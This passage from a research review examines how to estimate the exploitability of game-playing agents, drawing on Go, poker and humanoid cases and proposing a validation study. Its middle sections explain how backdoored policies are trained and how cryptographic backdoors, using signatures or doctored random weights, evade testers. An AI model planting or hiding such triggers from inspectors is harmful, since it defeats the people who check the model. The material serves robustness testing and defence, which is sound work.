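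They also prove that finding a small certificate can be hard even when one exists. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always find one close to the smallest in size. A program that can explore the game only by trying moves may need time exponential in the size of the smallest certificate, because it might try the decisive line of play last. Checking a finished certificate only takes time proportional to its size.

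### Games known only through play

The 2020 method can jump to any point in the tree, and its experiments assume that the probabilities of chance events are known. Many simulators only let a program play from the start and observe what happens. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) extends certificates to this case. Its program estimates the chance probabilities from the games it played and widens the payoff limits to allow for sampling error.

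For a chance event with $A$ possible outcomes that has come up $m$ times in $t$ games, the allowance is the range of payoffs that could follow, multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{A\ln 2 + \ln(t^2 C n)}{2m}}$$

where $C$ is the number of chance events in the expanded tree and $n$ is the number of players. Suppose a coin flip has come up 1,000 times in 10,000 games between two players, and the tree contains 100 chance events. The allowance is then about 11% of the payoff range. Halving it would take about four times as many flips.

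After $t$ games, the payoff limits are correct with probability at least $1 - 2/t^2$. Zhang and Sandholm used them to find equilibria, but because the limits hold for all strategies at once, a tester who knows the victim's move probabilities could also use them to bound the victim's loss. The simulator still has to list the legal moves and give correct limits on the payoffs that could follow each position.

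In versions of Goofspiel with 54,421 nodes and Leduc poker with 166,366 nodes, the program could guarantee a limit smaller than the whole range of payoffs (20 points in Goofspiel and 26 in Leduc) before it had played as many games as the tree has nodes. This is a low standard for a useful guarantee.

### Exact certificates in small games

When a game is small enough to solve, a certificate can limit how much a strategy could lose. A player who wants to profit from a weak opponent has to depart from equilibrium, which makes the player exploitable too. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, July 2026), a program builds a new strategy from what it has observed, calculates an exact best response to that strategy over the whole game tree, and rejects the strategy if it could lose more than a chosen budget. In Leduc poker, the budget was 0.15 chips a hand.

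Li and Huang then played the program against an opponent that recalculated its best response whenever the program changed strategy. The worst expected loss on any hand was 0.0633 chips, exactly the certified limit for that strategy. Without the budget, the program lost 1.79 chips a hand to the same kind of opponent. In 36,000 hands across three games, they found no loss above its certified limit, apart from tiny calculation errors.

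The experiments also show why match results can't replace a certificate. Li and Huang compared their program, which has certificates, with a simpler one that used the same observations but played a full best response to its model of the opponent half the time. Against 24 weak opponents, the two programs won almost the same amount, 0.209 and 0.227 chips a hand. But against a best response, the simpler program could lose 2.04 chips a hand, while the one with certificates could lose 0.15.

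These games are tiny, however. Leduc poker has 288 information sets, and the largest poker game that Li and Huang tested has 780. In Leduc, calculating a certificate took 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds to find the strategy being certified. In limit hold'em, the same kind of calculation took Johanson and colleagues about a day, and Li and Huang's program has to repeat it for each new candidate strategy.

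### Checking a network against every opponent move

For simulated humanoids, a tester could try to combine the two approaches. The range calculation would allow the blocker to apply any legal force at each of its joints, instead of allowing small errors in what the runner observes. The tester would work out the range of positions this could lead to, then the range of the runner's responses, and so on for as many steps as possible. If the runner were still standing in every position in the final range, no blocker could knock it over within that time.

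Gleave told Filan that an unknown environment is one obstacle to verification. CAROL made some progress on this by learning a model of the environment, and it extended guarantees on total reward to robots with continuous movements. But its ranges soon became too wide to be useful, even for tiny alterations, and a blocker's legal movements would probably widen them even faster.

Exact methods avoid these widening ranges, but they can take far too long. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A network with 100 of these units has up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations of active and inactive units. Checking ten steps of play involves ten copies of the network, and so up to $2^{1000}$ combinations. Good solvers can rule out most combinations without examining them, but Katz and colleagues proved in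 2017 that even simple questions about such networks are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

In a board game, if the victim always gives the same reply to the same moves, the tester can try every sequence of opponent moves. With ten legal moves per turn, covering the opponent's next six moves takes a million lines of play, and covering the next 12 takes a trillion. A six-move search can prove that the victim won't lose within those six moves, but the victim's position may already be lost.

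A proof about a few steps can cover a whole game if the tester finds a set of safe states that the victim always returns to. For the runner, the proof would have to show that from any state in the set, whatever the blocker does, the runner stays upright for the next ten steps and is then back in the set. The same proof would then cover the next ten steps, and so on until the game ends. The set must also include the normal starting positions, so no such set exists if a blocker can trip the runner from those positions.

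## What changes when the opponents' model class is unknown?

A proof covers only the opponents in $\Sigma$, and a match or a search tests only a few of them. The tester therefore has to decide which opponents belong in $\Sigma$ before estimating anything, but Filan worried that the tester may not know which ones to include.

### Nested classes

Let $e_\Sigma(\pi)$ be the victim's exploitability when the worst case is taken over the class $\Sigma$. If every opponent in $\Sigma_1$ is also in $\Sigma_2$, then

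$$e_{\Sigma_1}(\pi) \le e_{\Sigma_2}(\pi)$$

A lower bound on a policy's vulnerability to one class of opponents also holds for any larger class that contains it, so even an exact figure for the smaller class is only a lower bound for the larger one. An upper bound is guaranteed only for the class it was proved for and for smaller classes inside it.

A policy's exploitability can differ greatly between opponent classes. Suppose a penalty taker alternates between left and right, and scores whenever the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. A goalkeeper that knows nothing about earlier kicks, not even how many there have been, saves half the kicks however it mixes its dives. A kicker playing perfectly would also score half the time, so this kicker's exploitability is 0 for that class. A goalkeeper that remembers the previous kick can save every shot after the first. For a class that includes this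 goalkeeper, exploitability is close to the game's maximum of 0.5 goals per kick.

Memory is only one of the things a tester may not know about an opponent.

| What is unknown | A narrow assumption | An opponent it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and memory | The opponent reacts only to the current state | A goalkeeper that remembers the last kick |
| Compute | The opponent trains for 20 million steps | One that trains for a billion |
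| Access to the victim | The opponent sees only the victim's moves | One that reads the victim's activations |
| Permitted actions | The opponent bets only the amounts the victim planned for | One that bets other legal amounts |
| Goals | A partner wants the shared task to succeed | One that wants it to fail |

Often neither of two opponent classes contains the other. Gleave told Filan that the OpenAI team had pushed one of the humanoid victims with random forces, and that the victims coped well. But a blocker can't apply a force from across the arena, and a random push doesn't resemble a blocker lying on the ground. The result therefore doesn't bound the harm an adversarial policy could do.

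### A policy that resigns to one opponent

Gleave's example of an optimal policy that resigns to one particular opponent shows how much it can matter to leave a single opponent out of the model class. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li et al., 2022) describes this kind of policy as two policies in one. The first plays to win, and the second takes over and loses once a trigger appears. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses the same definition. The trigger can be something the opponent does.

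Suppose the first policy plays a symmetric game perfectly, and the trigger is one sequence for the opponent's first eight moves, with ten options for each move. There are $10^8$ possible sequences, so an opponent that moves at random hits the trigger about once in $10^8$ games. By the $3/N$ rule, a tester needs about $3 \times 10^8$ random games for a 95% chance of seeing it. At one game a second, that takes nine and a half years. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the policy's exploitability is 0 for the class of opponents that never play the sequence, and 1 for the class of all opponents.

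If the victim is deterministic and the game has no chance events, trying every sequence once is better than playing at random, because it is certain to find the trigger in at most $10^8$ games. But each extra move in the trigger multiplies that maximum by ten.

Training an adversary wouldn't help much either. Seven correct moves followed by a wrong one earn the same result as eight wrong ones, so the adversary has nothing to learn from until it happens to play the whole sequence. If each correct move made the victim play noticeably worse, the adversary could find the moves one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, or 80 in total. Accidental weaknesses are probably closer to this case, since nobody designed them to stay hidden. The humanoid adversaries found their victims' weaknesses from a reward given only at the end of the game.

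In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) built policies for simulated humanoids and ants that start losing when an opponent performs a trigger. They first trained a policy to lose as quickly as possible. They then recorded games in which the victim switched from a normal policy to the losing one when its opponent performed the trigger, and trained a single network with memory to imitate those games. The network contains no explicit switch that an inspector could find in the code. It did about as well as ordinary policies against normal opponents, but its win rate fell by 17% to 37% when the opponent performed the trigger.

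The trigger in these experiments was standing still. Gleave's group had tested the original humanoids against a motionless opponent, and the same test would probably have exposed this backdoor. For less obvious triggers, Guo and colleagues train an opponent to reduce the victim's reward, then make it stand still for 50 steps and check whether the victim collapses. They repeat this with different random seeds and report that the method separated all the backdoored policies from the clean ones. But the method trains an adversary, so it doesn't answer Filan's question. Guo and colleagues also point out that the search space is huge, because the trigger is a sequence of continuous actions of unknown length.

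### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Cryptography can make a trigger much harder to find than a sequence of eight moves. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, such as a program that approves or rejects loan applications, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their setting, a dishonest trainer delivers a classifier but keeps a secret key. The key lets the trainer flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly.

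How well the backdoor is hidden depends on the tester's access. A black-box tester can only choose inputs and observe outputs. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a white-box tester also has every weight and the training data.

The backdoor designed to evade black-box testers uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message. The trainer adds a routine that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. If the signature is valid, the routine changes the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier works as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input where the classifier's answers with and without the backdoor differ.

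This works for any classifier. The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist and that the tester has a realistic amount of computing time. A white-box tester might notice the checking routine in the code but couldn't find an input that triggers it.

Hiding a backdoor from white-box testers is harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues do it only for networks with one hidden layer. In one such network, the hidden units compute cosines of random combinations of the inputs, and training adjusts only the weights on those cosines. The dishonest trainer changes only the distribution from which the random numbers are drawn. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, cos 60° = 0.5 becomes cos 240° = −0.5. The weighted sum therefore changes sign too, which flips the network's answer.

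A tester would have to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to tell the doctored numbers from genuine ones, and cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve these problems. A similar backdoor for ReLU networks relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, a statistical problem that involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

Suppose an honest training method always produces robust classifiers, and an efficient test passes all of them. The test must also pass almost all the backdoored versions, because these results rule out an efficient test that distinguishes the two. So no efficient test can pass every robust classifier and fail every vulnerable one. A test can avoid mistakes by certifying neither kind.

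A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that randomised smoothing blocks any backdoor that needs only a small change to the input. But a trainer who knows how much noise the smoothing will add can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change.

### Planted and accidental weaknesses

The theorems are about a trainer who deliberately plants a weakness and keeps the key. They don't show that accidental weaknesses, such as KataGo's, are hard to detect. Nothing in ordinary self-play favors producing a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that anyone can potentially exploit a natural weakness. Planted weaknesses are a greater risk to people who get a policy from a stranger than to developers who train their own, provided that nobody has tampered with the developers' code or random numbers.

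The theorems also concern classifiers. To use a similar backdoor in a game, the opponent would have to communicate the key through legal moves. This might be possible in Go, where the placement of stones can encode a number, but it would be much harder for a humanoid that has to stay upright.

Later papers describe other limits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pre-trained networks don't have, and that nobody had tested the construction on a real architecture. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers more kinds of network but relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use.

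Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine network, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the key. A tester can therefore discover that the network is vulnerable, which is what matters for estimating vulnerability, even though they can't tell whether anyone planted a backdoor in it.

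### Partners who sabotage

In a zero-sum game, maximizing the opponent's reward also minimizes the victim's, but in a cooperative game the tester has to choose the other player's objective.

Suppose two partners each choose left or right, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. One of them can also walk away, which gives both players −1. An adversary that only minimises the victim's score will always walk away, so every victim scores −1 and the tester cannot tell which victim is better.

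*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* excludes this adversary by requiring the other player to be rational, meaning its policy must be a best response to at least one policy the victim could have played. Walking away is never a best response, so the adversary has to choose left or right. A victim that always goes left then scores 0 in the worst case, while one that picks a side at random scores 0.5. In a zero-sum game, the requirement doesn't change the worst case, because the most damaging opponent is already a best response to the victim.

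The paper tests this in a version of a game where two players collect red and green coins, earn a reward for bringing the same colour, and can't see where the other is. The table shows the average reward of three victims. Regret here means how much worse the victim does with a partner than another trained policy does with the same partner.

| How the victim trained | Reward in training | Unrestricted adversary | Rational, minimises reward | Rational, maximises regret |
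|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against rational adversaries that minimise reward | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against rational adversaries that maximise regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted adversary collects no coins, so every victim scores zero. The regret-maximising attack shows that the self-play victim is much more fragile than the other two. But the reward-minimising attack barely affects it, so it would look like the most robust of the three if judged by that attack alone. Even when the class of opponents is sensible, a search may not find the worst opponent in it.

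In Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a kitchen, a self-play victim scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a rational adversary. The victim had learned to expect both cooks to move clockwise around each other. The adversary moved anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. This failure is useful to know about because a well-meaning partner could easily move anticlockwise too.

Rationality is still a weak requirement. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves, so it counts as rational. But if the victim also goes straight, they crash, and each loses 10 points in the paper's version. The rational class therefore includes a driver who will crash into the victim.

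The method also trains its adversaries, and the paper gives no guarantee that they end up rational. A tester can avoid that training by using cross-play. This restricts the class of opponents in a similar way, because each policy in the pool has normally learned to do well with some partner. However, cross-play will miss the anticlockwise cook if every policy in the pool moves clockwise.

### Attackers in another role

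A tester may also be wrong about which role the attacker will have. In Kick and Defend, the published attacks all used an adversarial goalkeeper. Gleave told Filan that his group had tried adversarial kickers early on, but concentrated on goalkeepers because those attacks worked better. A goalkeeper wins if the kicker never kicks the ball, whereas an adversarial kicker has to score as well as make the goalkeeper fail. Gleave suspected that such a kicker exists but would be harder to train. The results are therefore weak evidence about how vulnerable the goalkeepers are.

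The attacker might not be a player in the victim's game. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents, which shared the victims' environment but had no part in their task. These agents didn't know the victims' rewards, but earned their own when the victims failed. A second network estimated how much each step had contributed, using only what the neutral agents could observe.

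On a StarCraft II map where two teams of eight marines fight, the victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8%. On a simulated highway with three victim cars, three neutral attackers and two other cars, it fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection, it fell from 72% to 28%.

These figures compare an attack with no attack, so they don't show how much harm three ordinary or randomly moving cars would have done. Some of the loss may come from cars being in the way, which even a good driver couldn't prevent. Gleave's group separated physical obstruction from confusion by hiding the opponent's position from the victim, and the same test would help here.

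A two-player analysis could completely miss an attack that involves a third party $\tau$, because the victim's payoff is then $v(\pi,\sigma,\tau)$. A proof that covers every $\sigma$ but assumes that $\tau$ is absent guarantees nothing if $\tau$ is present.

The number of attackers matters too. Peng and colleagues tested an existing defence on a StarCraft II map with one marine on each side, and the victim won 82% of games under attack. When they changed the number of neutral attackers and retrained them, the victim won only 38%.

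### Choosing a class anyway

The most cautious class includes every legal move by everyone who could affect the victim. An upper bound for this class also covers all the narrower ones, so the tester doesn't have to guess the opponent's architecture or training. But computing one took 76 processor-days even for limit hold'em, and nobody can do it for the humanoids. The bound may also be too pessimistic. It gives the resigning policy the worst possible score even if nobody will ever find the trigger, and in a cooperative game the class includes partners who sabotage the victim.

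Another option is to limit the opponents' compute. Let $\Sigma_C$ contain every opponent that an attacker could find with compute $C$. These classes are nested, so the worst loss cannot fall as $C$ grows, and a tester could report how much compute it takes to reach a given loss.

Nobody knows the best way to use the compute, so a tester who tries one training method with budget $C$ gets only a lower bound for $\Sigma_C$. A better method may find a more damaging opponent with the same budget.

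The tester also has to specify what the attacker already knows. An attacker who has to guess the eight-move trigger may need $10^8$ games, while one who already knows the trigger needs only one game.

Bogdanov and colleagues' main result is a more extreme example. It concerns deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that shrinks the input, and whose later layers can stretch or shrink distances only within limits. All such networks contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find these pairs in an honestly trained network. A dishonest trainer can build in a key that produces them for any input. Even someone with unlimited compute can't reliably tell whether a network has such a key, though they could find the pairs by exhaustive search. The weakness therefore exists whether or not the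 trainer is honest, but only someone with the key or enormous computing power can exploit it.

A tester can also report a figure for each of several opponent classes instead of choosing one. For the runner in You Shall Not Pass, the report might look like this, where each row's class includes the opponents in the row above and adds more.

| Opponents included | Runner's loss rate against the worst of them | What the figure requires |
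|---|---|---|
| Random and motionless blockers | Under 1% | Matches |
| The ordinary blocker | 47% | Matches, if the blocker already exists |
| An adversary trained for 20 million steps | 86% | Training the adversary |
| Every legal blocker | Between 86% and 100% | A proof, to narrow the range |

Readers who expect only ordinary opponents can use the second row, and those who expect a deliberate attack can use the third. A table like this takes more work than a single estimate, and the tester still has to think of which classes of opponent to include. Without training an adversary, the tester would have had only the first two measurements, and the last row would have read "between 47% and 100%".

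## How well have cheap estimates matched what trained adversaries found?

The runner in You Shall Not Pass lost little more than half as often in ordinary matches as it did against a trained adversary. The fullest evidence on how often tests that don't train an adversary underestimate vulnerability by this much comes from Go. Researchers have repeatedly attacked the program KataGo and published both the tests it passed and the adversaries that then beat it.

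### KataGo's record before the attack

Before anyone trained an adversary against KataGo, almost everything known about it suggested that it was safe. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and when it searched a few hundred positions per move, it was far better than the best human players. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it for practice and analysis since 2019. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that there were no known earlier cases of anyone exploiting the weaknesses it describes.

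Wang's group first trained an adversary for about 20 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), 0.13% of the compute they estimate was used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The adversary secured one corner and scattered a few stones elsewhere. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the rules KataGo had trained with, an area that still contains enemy stones doesn't count as territory, so KataGo lost. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, so this exploit depends heavily on the scoring rule.

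The adversary could no longer win once KataGo searched 32 positions per move, and a rule against passing too early stopped it completely. A tester who stopped there would have reported that KataGo was safe if it used search.

The researchers instead repeated the attack on the patched program, which produced the cyclic adversary. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. Training it took about 2,200 GPU-days, 14% of a low estimate of KataGo's own training compute. An earlier version from the same run, trained with 7.6% of that estimate, won 94% of games against the patched program.

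The cyclic adversary is a poor Go player. A public server ranked it around 17 kyu, a novice's level, over more than 2,300 games, and a novice on the research team beat it. A tester who wanted strong opponents for a cross-play pool would have had no reason to include anything like it.

People can also learn the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving that program a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He beat Leela Zero too, although the adversary had won only 6.1% of its games against that program. The win rate of an adversary trained against another program can therefore greatly understate how vulnerable a new victim is to the same attack.

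### What quick tests of KataGo showed

The researchers also wrote four simple attacks that needed no training. One played random legal moves, one played random moves near the edge, one played around the edge in a spiral, and one mirrored KataGo's moves. Against KataGo without search, the edge attack won 45% of games when it played white. None of the four worked well once KataGo searched at least four positions per move. They almost never beat the patched program, even when it played without search, but the cyclic adversary beat that program in all 1,048 games.

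So the scripted attacks gave some indication that the original network was vulnerable, but none that the patched one was. They were also modelled on a trained adversary's behaviour, so a tester who had never seen that behaviour might not have thought of them.

Lan and colleagues' search for misleading positions would have been similarly falsely reassuring. Its success rate with one added stone fell sharply between 25 and 50 simulations per move, and anyone who extended that trend to 4,096 simulations would have expected hardly any errors.

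Another test that takes little compute is to let the victim search longer and see whether it picks a different move. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, searching 1,600 positions per move, had made the move that lost the game. When it searched 500,000, it found a winning move in eight. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, and let it search a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. A tester who used KataGo with more search to check the moves would have caught most of the mistakes in the first group and none in the second. The positions also came from the adversary's games.

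### Defences that passed the old test

Once an adversary exists, playing it against a new version of the victim takes little compute. In December 2022, KataGo's developer added cyclic positions as starting points for a small share of training games (0.08% at first). By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network searching 32 positions per move. After about 1,150 GPU-days of further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

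Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences in this way. The first was KataGo's own training on cyclic positions, which continued into 2024. The second was nine rounds of training the victim against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved victim. For the third, they built a new Go program around a transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual kind of neural network judges groups of stones too locally.

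Each defence did well against the attacks that already existed. KataGo's newer networks stopped losing to the original adversary. The victim from the arms race lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, as long as it used some search. The transformer program lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary. The next table shows how the defences did against new adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained. Compute is a share of the victim's training compute and includes the compute used to train the earlier adversary from which each new one started.

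| Victim | Positions it searched per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Arms-race victim | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Arms-race victim | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Arms-race victim | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
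| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks odd because the transformer program had trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the original adversary had already taken about 2,200. The extra training against the transformer took roughly 410 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer.

All but one of these adversaries won with some version of the cyclic attack. The exception, in the first row, used the trick in which KataGo gives away two stones and can't recapture. The cyclic versions differ in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against every version in the same way, by capturing the inner group first. The defended networks had apparently learned to handle particular shapes.

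Even a few wins by the old adversary were a useful warning. It plays like a novice and should never beat a strong program, so its 2.5% win rate against the transformer was a sign of a weakness, as were its occasional wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. All three programs did turn out to be vulnerable, and people later used the cyclic attack to beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. A win rate of zero was much less informative, as the May 2023 network showed.

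In one case, an ordinary match gave a higher lower bound on vulnerability than a trained adversary did. The 2022 version of KataGo beat the arms-race victim in 66% of games when both programs searched 4,096 positions per move, while the best dedicated adversary won 59%. The match showed that the defence had made the victim weaker at normal Go, but it showed nothing about how the victim handled rings of stones.

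The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results can't show whether KataGo's later networks have the weakness. Given the record so far, though, a network's wins against the published adversaries are a poor reason to trust it.

### Cheaper and costlier attacks on one victim

In Go, researchers often ran the low-compute tests and the trained adversaries against the victim under different conditions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. They trained an agent called DORA for a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, and then attacked it in several ways.

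DORA was first tested against top human players, who could practise against it as often as they liked before the official games. It still scored 78% over 26 games, after a correction to reduce the effect of luck. This was a fairly demanding test for one that used no trained adversary, and DORA passed it easily.

The strongest attack started from copies of DORA's two networks, one that proposes moves and one that evaluates positions, and trained both to beat the frozen original. It won 90.5% of games. A version that trained only the network that evaluates positions, and still chose from the moves DORA proposed, won 65.7%. A standard reinforcement learning method that treated DORA as a black box won 77.0%.

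A copy of DORA would score 50% against the original. Measured from that baseline, the strongest attack gained 40.5 points, the black-box attack 27 and the weaker version 15.7, so the weaker version found 39% of the loss that the strongest attack found. The weaker version resembles the search methods that pick from the victim's likely moves and score them with a value network, except that it trains the value network first. A search without this training would probably have found less.

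The weaker version was more useful for comparing two victims. Bakhtin and colleagues also attacked DORA when it looked for additional candidate moves during play. This change lowered the strongest attack's win rate from 90.5% to 85.8% and the weaker version's from 65.7% to 60.5%, a drop of about five points in each case. This is only one pair of victims, and they share networks, but it suggests that an estimate that takes little compute can be far too low and still rank policies correctly.

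Poker researchers have the tools to check this on more victims. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing no-limit hold'em programs with both local best response, which looks one action ahead, and an opponent trained by deep reinforcement learning. It also supplies victims of very different quality, from a player who always calls to a program with tens of thousands of lines of expert rules. If the trained opponent wins more from a victim than local best response does, the difference is a loss that local best response missed. Local best response can also win more than the trained opponent, as Timbers and colleagues found with a few simple hold'em strategies.

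### Trained adversaries disagree with each other

The trained adversary's result, treated so far as the correct answer, is also only a lower bound on vulnerability, and it can be far too low. In the arms race, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the victims they had trained to beat, so those three victims looked robust. The ninth adversary later beat all of them, even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

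Two adversaries can also have very different win rates against the same victim. The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final arms-race victim searching 4,096 positions per move. Another adversary, trained separately from an early starting point, levelled off at 4%. It had used about a fifth as much compute, but anyone watching its training curve would have had good reason to stop there.

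The method of Timbers and colleagues had a similar problem across games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the method beat their copy of AlphaZero at Go in 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and in 65% when it searched 800 positions per move. Together with the method's failure against the finished chess program, these results would suggest that AlphaZero is vulnerable at Go and safe at chess, but the matches against Stockfish contradict this.

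This makes it hard to tell whether a test that doesn't train an adversary is right. Suppose such a test had flagged the victim from round five of the arms race as vulnerable. The fifth adversary's poor result would have made the warning look like a false alarm, and only the ninth adversary's result would have shown that it was correct. A test is clearly wrong, however, if it rates a victim as safe and a trained adversary beats that victim in 90% of games.

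Comparisons with trained adversaries are therefore more reliable for finding weaknesses that low-compute tests missed than for finding false alarms. Published cases are also a biased sample, because a successful attack on a famous program is much more likely to become a paper than a failed attack on a program that had passed every low-compute test. The Go results prove that these tests can miss severe weaknesses, but they can't be used to estimate the proportion of policies for which this happens.

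### A study that would measure predictive value

None of these experiments recorded low-compute scores for a large set of victims and then trained adversaries against all of them. Without such an experiment, we can't tell whether the scores predict what trained adversaries find.

The study needs many finished policies for one game, say 50. They should come from several training methods, with several seeds of each, because robustness varied between seeds in Laser Tag. They should also be about equally good against ordinary opponents. If they range from beginner to expert, almost any measure of skill will appear to predict exploitability, much as value errors did when Kovařík and colleagues compared copies saved throughout training.

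The researchers would then compute every score that doesn't require a trained adversary and publish the results before anyone trains one. The scores could include the worst cross-play result, the amount a short search wins, the average regret in weak states and the value network's error. Publishing them first prevents testers from designing a test around a known exploit, as happened with the scripted attacks on KataGo.

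Next, they would train adversaries against every victim at several fixed budgets, such as 1%, 5% and 25% of the victim's training compute. Tseng and colleagues define a suitable measure, the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games. They note that experiments can only put an upper limit on it, because somebody may find a more efficient attack. To reduce that problem, the study should use at least three attack methods with three seeds each, then retest the best adversary for each victim on new games. Victims that no adversary beats should be recorded as "not beaten within this budget", not as safe.

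The natural way to compare a cheap score with the results is a rank correlation. Rank the $n$ victims by the score and again by their loss to the best adversary, and let $d_i$ be the difference between victim $i$'s two ranks. If there are no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 when the two rankings agree completely, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If five victims rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by the score and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by the trained adversaries' results, the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

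Five victims would be far too few for a firm conclusion. With 20, a score unrelated to vulnerability would still have a correlation above 0.45 or below −0.45 with the trained adversaries' results about one time in 20. With 50, those thresholds shrink to about ±0.28. Testing ten scores raises the chance that at least one looks good by luck, so it is worth checking the best one on new victims.

The study should report a correlation for each attack budget, since a score might predict which victims lose to a quick attack but not which lose to a sustained one. It should also report how much of the loss each low-budget attack found, because a developer needs that to judge whether a policy is safe enough to deploy. The weaker attack on DORA would do well on ranking but badly on this second measure.

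The humanoid games would be feasible. Testing 50 victims with three methods and three seeds per method would mean training 450 adversaries. At eight hours each on four processor cores, this would take 150 days on one desktop computer or five days on 30 desktops. Training the victims would take longer, because each one trains for at least 34 times as many steps as an adversary. If a step takes equally long, 50 new victims would need about 570 days on one desktop. Using policies that other projects have already trained would avoid most of this training time.

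Most groups could not run the same study in full-sized Go, because training 50 adversaries like the cyclic one would take over 110,000 GPU-days. A smaller board would need less compute, but it might remove the weakness that the study is meant to detect. Wang's group found that the cyclic adversary wins only on boards of at least 12×12, so validating a score on 9×9 Go would not test whether it predicts the cyclic attack.
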